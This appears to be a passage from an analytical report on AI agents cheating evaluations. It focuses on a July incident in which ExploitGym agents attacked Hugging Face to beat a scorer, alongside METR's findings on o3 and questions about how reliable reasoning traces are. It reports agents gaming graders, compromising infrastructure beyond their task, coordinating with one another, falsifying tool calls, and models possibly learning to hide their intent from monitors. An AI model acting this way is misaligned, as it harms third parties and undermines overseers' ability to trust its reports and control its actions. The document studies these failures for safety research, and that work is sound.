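AISI saw a smaller version of the same thing. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later runs could build on earlier ones, so 9 in 43 isn't an estimate of how often an agent starting without that earlier work would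 do this.

### Effort on tasks that can't be solved

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of them ran for days. No OpenAI model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who built the test think some are impossible. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part.

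Incentives help explain this. An agent that can't solve its task honestly loses nothing by searching for a gap, so even a tiny chance of finding one makes the search worthwhile. Agents with solvable tasks could make better use of their time by working on those tasks.

Giving agents only solvable tasks would therefore remove much of the pressure, but probably not all. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the intended scope. In others, the agent left that scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

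These agents had also undergone selection in training before they started work. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more frequent as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Probing of infrastructure outside the task also increased during one of the training runs. Because of these changes, a failure rate measured early in training would have been out of date by the end. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. If the one-in-a-million rate in the running example came from such a protected setting and the agent then ran without those protections, the yearly risk could rise from 3.6 to 97 per cent.

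No useful selection cap would have applied to the agents in July. Each agent chose among options over many rounds, so the cap multiplied with each round, and the group then chose among its members' discoveries. The guarantee would have had to cover every strategy possible within the group's combined budget of compute and attempts.

### What reasoning traces say about aim

OpenAI said its models acted without malicious intent, "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, similarly concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Much of the evidence for such statements comes from reasoning traces, the text in which a model works out what to do before it acts.

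Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. The analysts found an interest in the scorer in 97 traces and an interest in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. They labelled no agent as wishing to damage Hugging Face. When they had to name each agent's main motive, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30. OpenAI's report instead describes agents that were trying to find the solutions online. On either account, the agents attacked as a means of scoring well. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels, so the accounts differ mostly over which motive was the main one. Wijk and colleagues say that the motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the labels in detail.

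The analysts also found a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100 traces. One agent with a very large budget left ended its run early for an experiment that other agents had urged on it. Like several others that took such risks, it thought it had already spoiled its own chance of a good score, so it gave up less than it seems. Even if a deployer had removed each agent's own gain from cheating, these agents would still have had a reason to help the others, so an incentive guarantee that assumed they cared only about their own scores would not have covered them.

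METR's work on o3 raises another difficulty for incentive guarantees. The model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation, and METR suggests that it learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the habit over. If so, a penalty added to the score after training may have little effect. The same incentive can also produce very different behaviour. People who tried METR's tasks earned more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. They did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

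An agent without malicious intent can still know that its action is wrong. Many of the agents in July wrote in their traces that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and carried on. Ethical objections seldom stopped an agent, though one refused to join and another vetoed a plan to email a data set's owner because it considered this social engineering. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity, but none did so.

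METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its behaviour was what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat barely reduced its cheating on one task. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although it may not have treated the scenario as real.

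MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many cases from that year that look deliberate and premeditated. It cites a finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the trace. The researcher behind that figure takes it to suggest that models often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A written rationale shows that the model chose the exploit, but not that it thought it was cheating. The other 28 per cent of episodes lack this evidence of choice.

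There is some evidence that traces are reliable. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to look for signs of reward hacking in the traces from 2,752 of its past queries to o3. People then read the 15 traces the classifier rated highest, along with 10 chosen at random. The flagged traces contained reasoning about reward hacking, and it closely matched the model's output. OpenAI says that in the July incident, too, the models were very open in their traces about trying to deceive the automated scorer.

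The July records have several weaknesses. Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. One agent in the incident wondered whether its thoughts were being logged, and an agent that was sure they were might have written something different.

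Training could make traces less reliable. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their own traces, since such training would teach them to hide their intentions. It adds that it might become more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. AISI's evidence is already mixed, and AISI can't say when its agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

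Some evidence about aim doesn't depend on the traces. The attack came mainly from agents with unsolved tasks, and there would have been no reason for that if the aim had been to hurt Hugging Face. The coordinator that had taken over its predecessor's notes assigned several agents to look for a link between Hugging Face and the ExploitGym programs, and appeared to lose interest in the attack when they found none. Both are what one would expect if the attack was a means to an end. A tester can check for this directly by making the honest route easier or the harmful one useless, and seeing whether the harmful behaviour stops.

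The table shows where each case falls on the four dimensions and, in the last column, the guarantee that would have covered it. That guarantee describes what the safeguard would have had to withstand, whether or not anyone could have built one at the time.

| Case | Information | Adaptivity | Compute | Aim, as far as the records show | Guarantee that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
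| METR: o3 on RE-Bench | The whole scoring function | Could adjust its work to the code it had read | One agent per run | A high score, often in knowing conflict with the user's intention | White-box for the scoring code |
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks | Hidden tests and source code, some of which it uncovered | Intermediate submissions | One agent per run | A high score | White-box, since the hidden material did not stay hidden |
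| Wijk and colleagues: ExploitGym agents | Documentation, software and credentials; a false belief about a learned grader | One submission each, but shared findings | About 1,200 agents, many running for days | Passing the test, and helping other agents | White-box for the software, adaptive black-box for any learned grader, both with a pooled budget |
| AISI: 10 of 122 runs | The live internet, by permission | Responses from real people and materials left by earlier agents | Sustained effort, mostly by one agent | Solving the challenge; unclear whether it knew that the people were real | White-box for a list of permitted addresses and actions |
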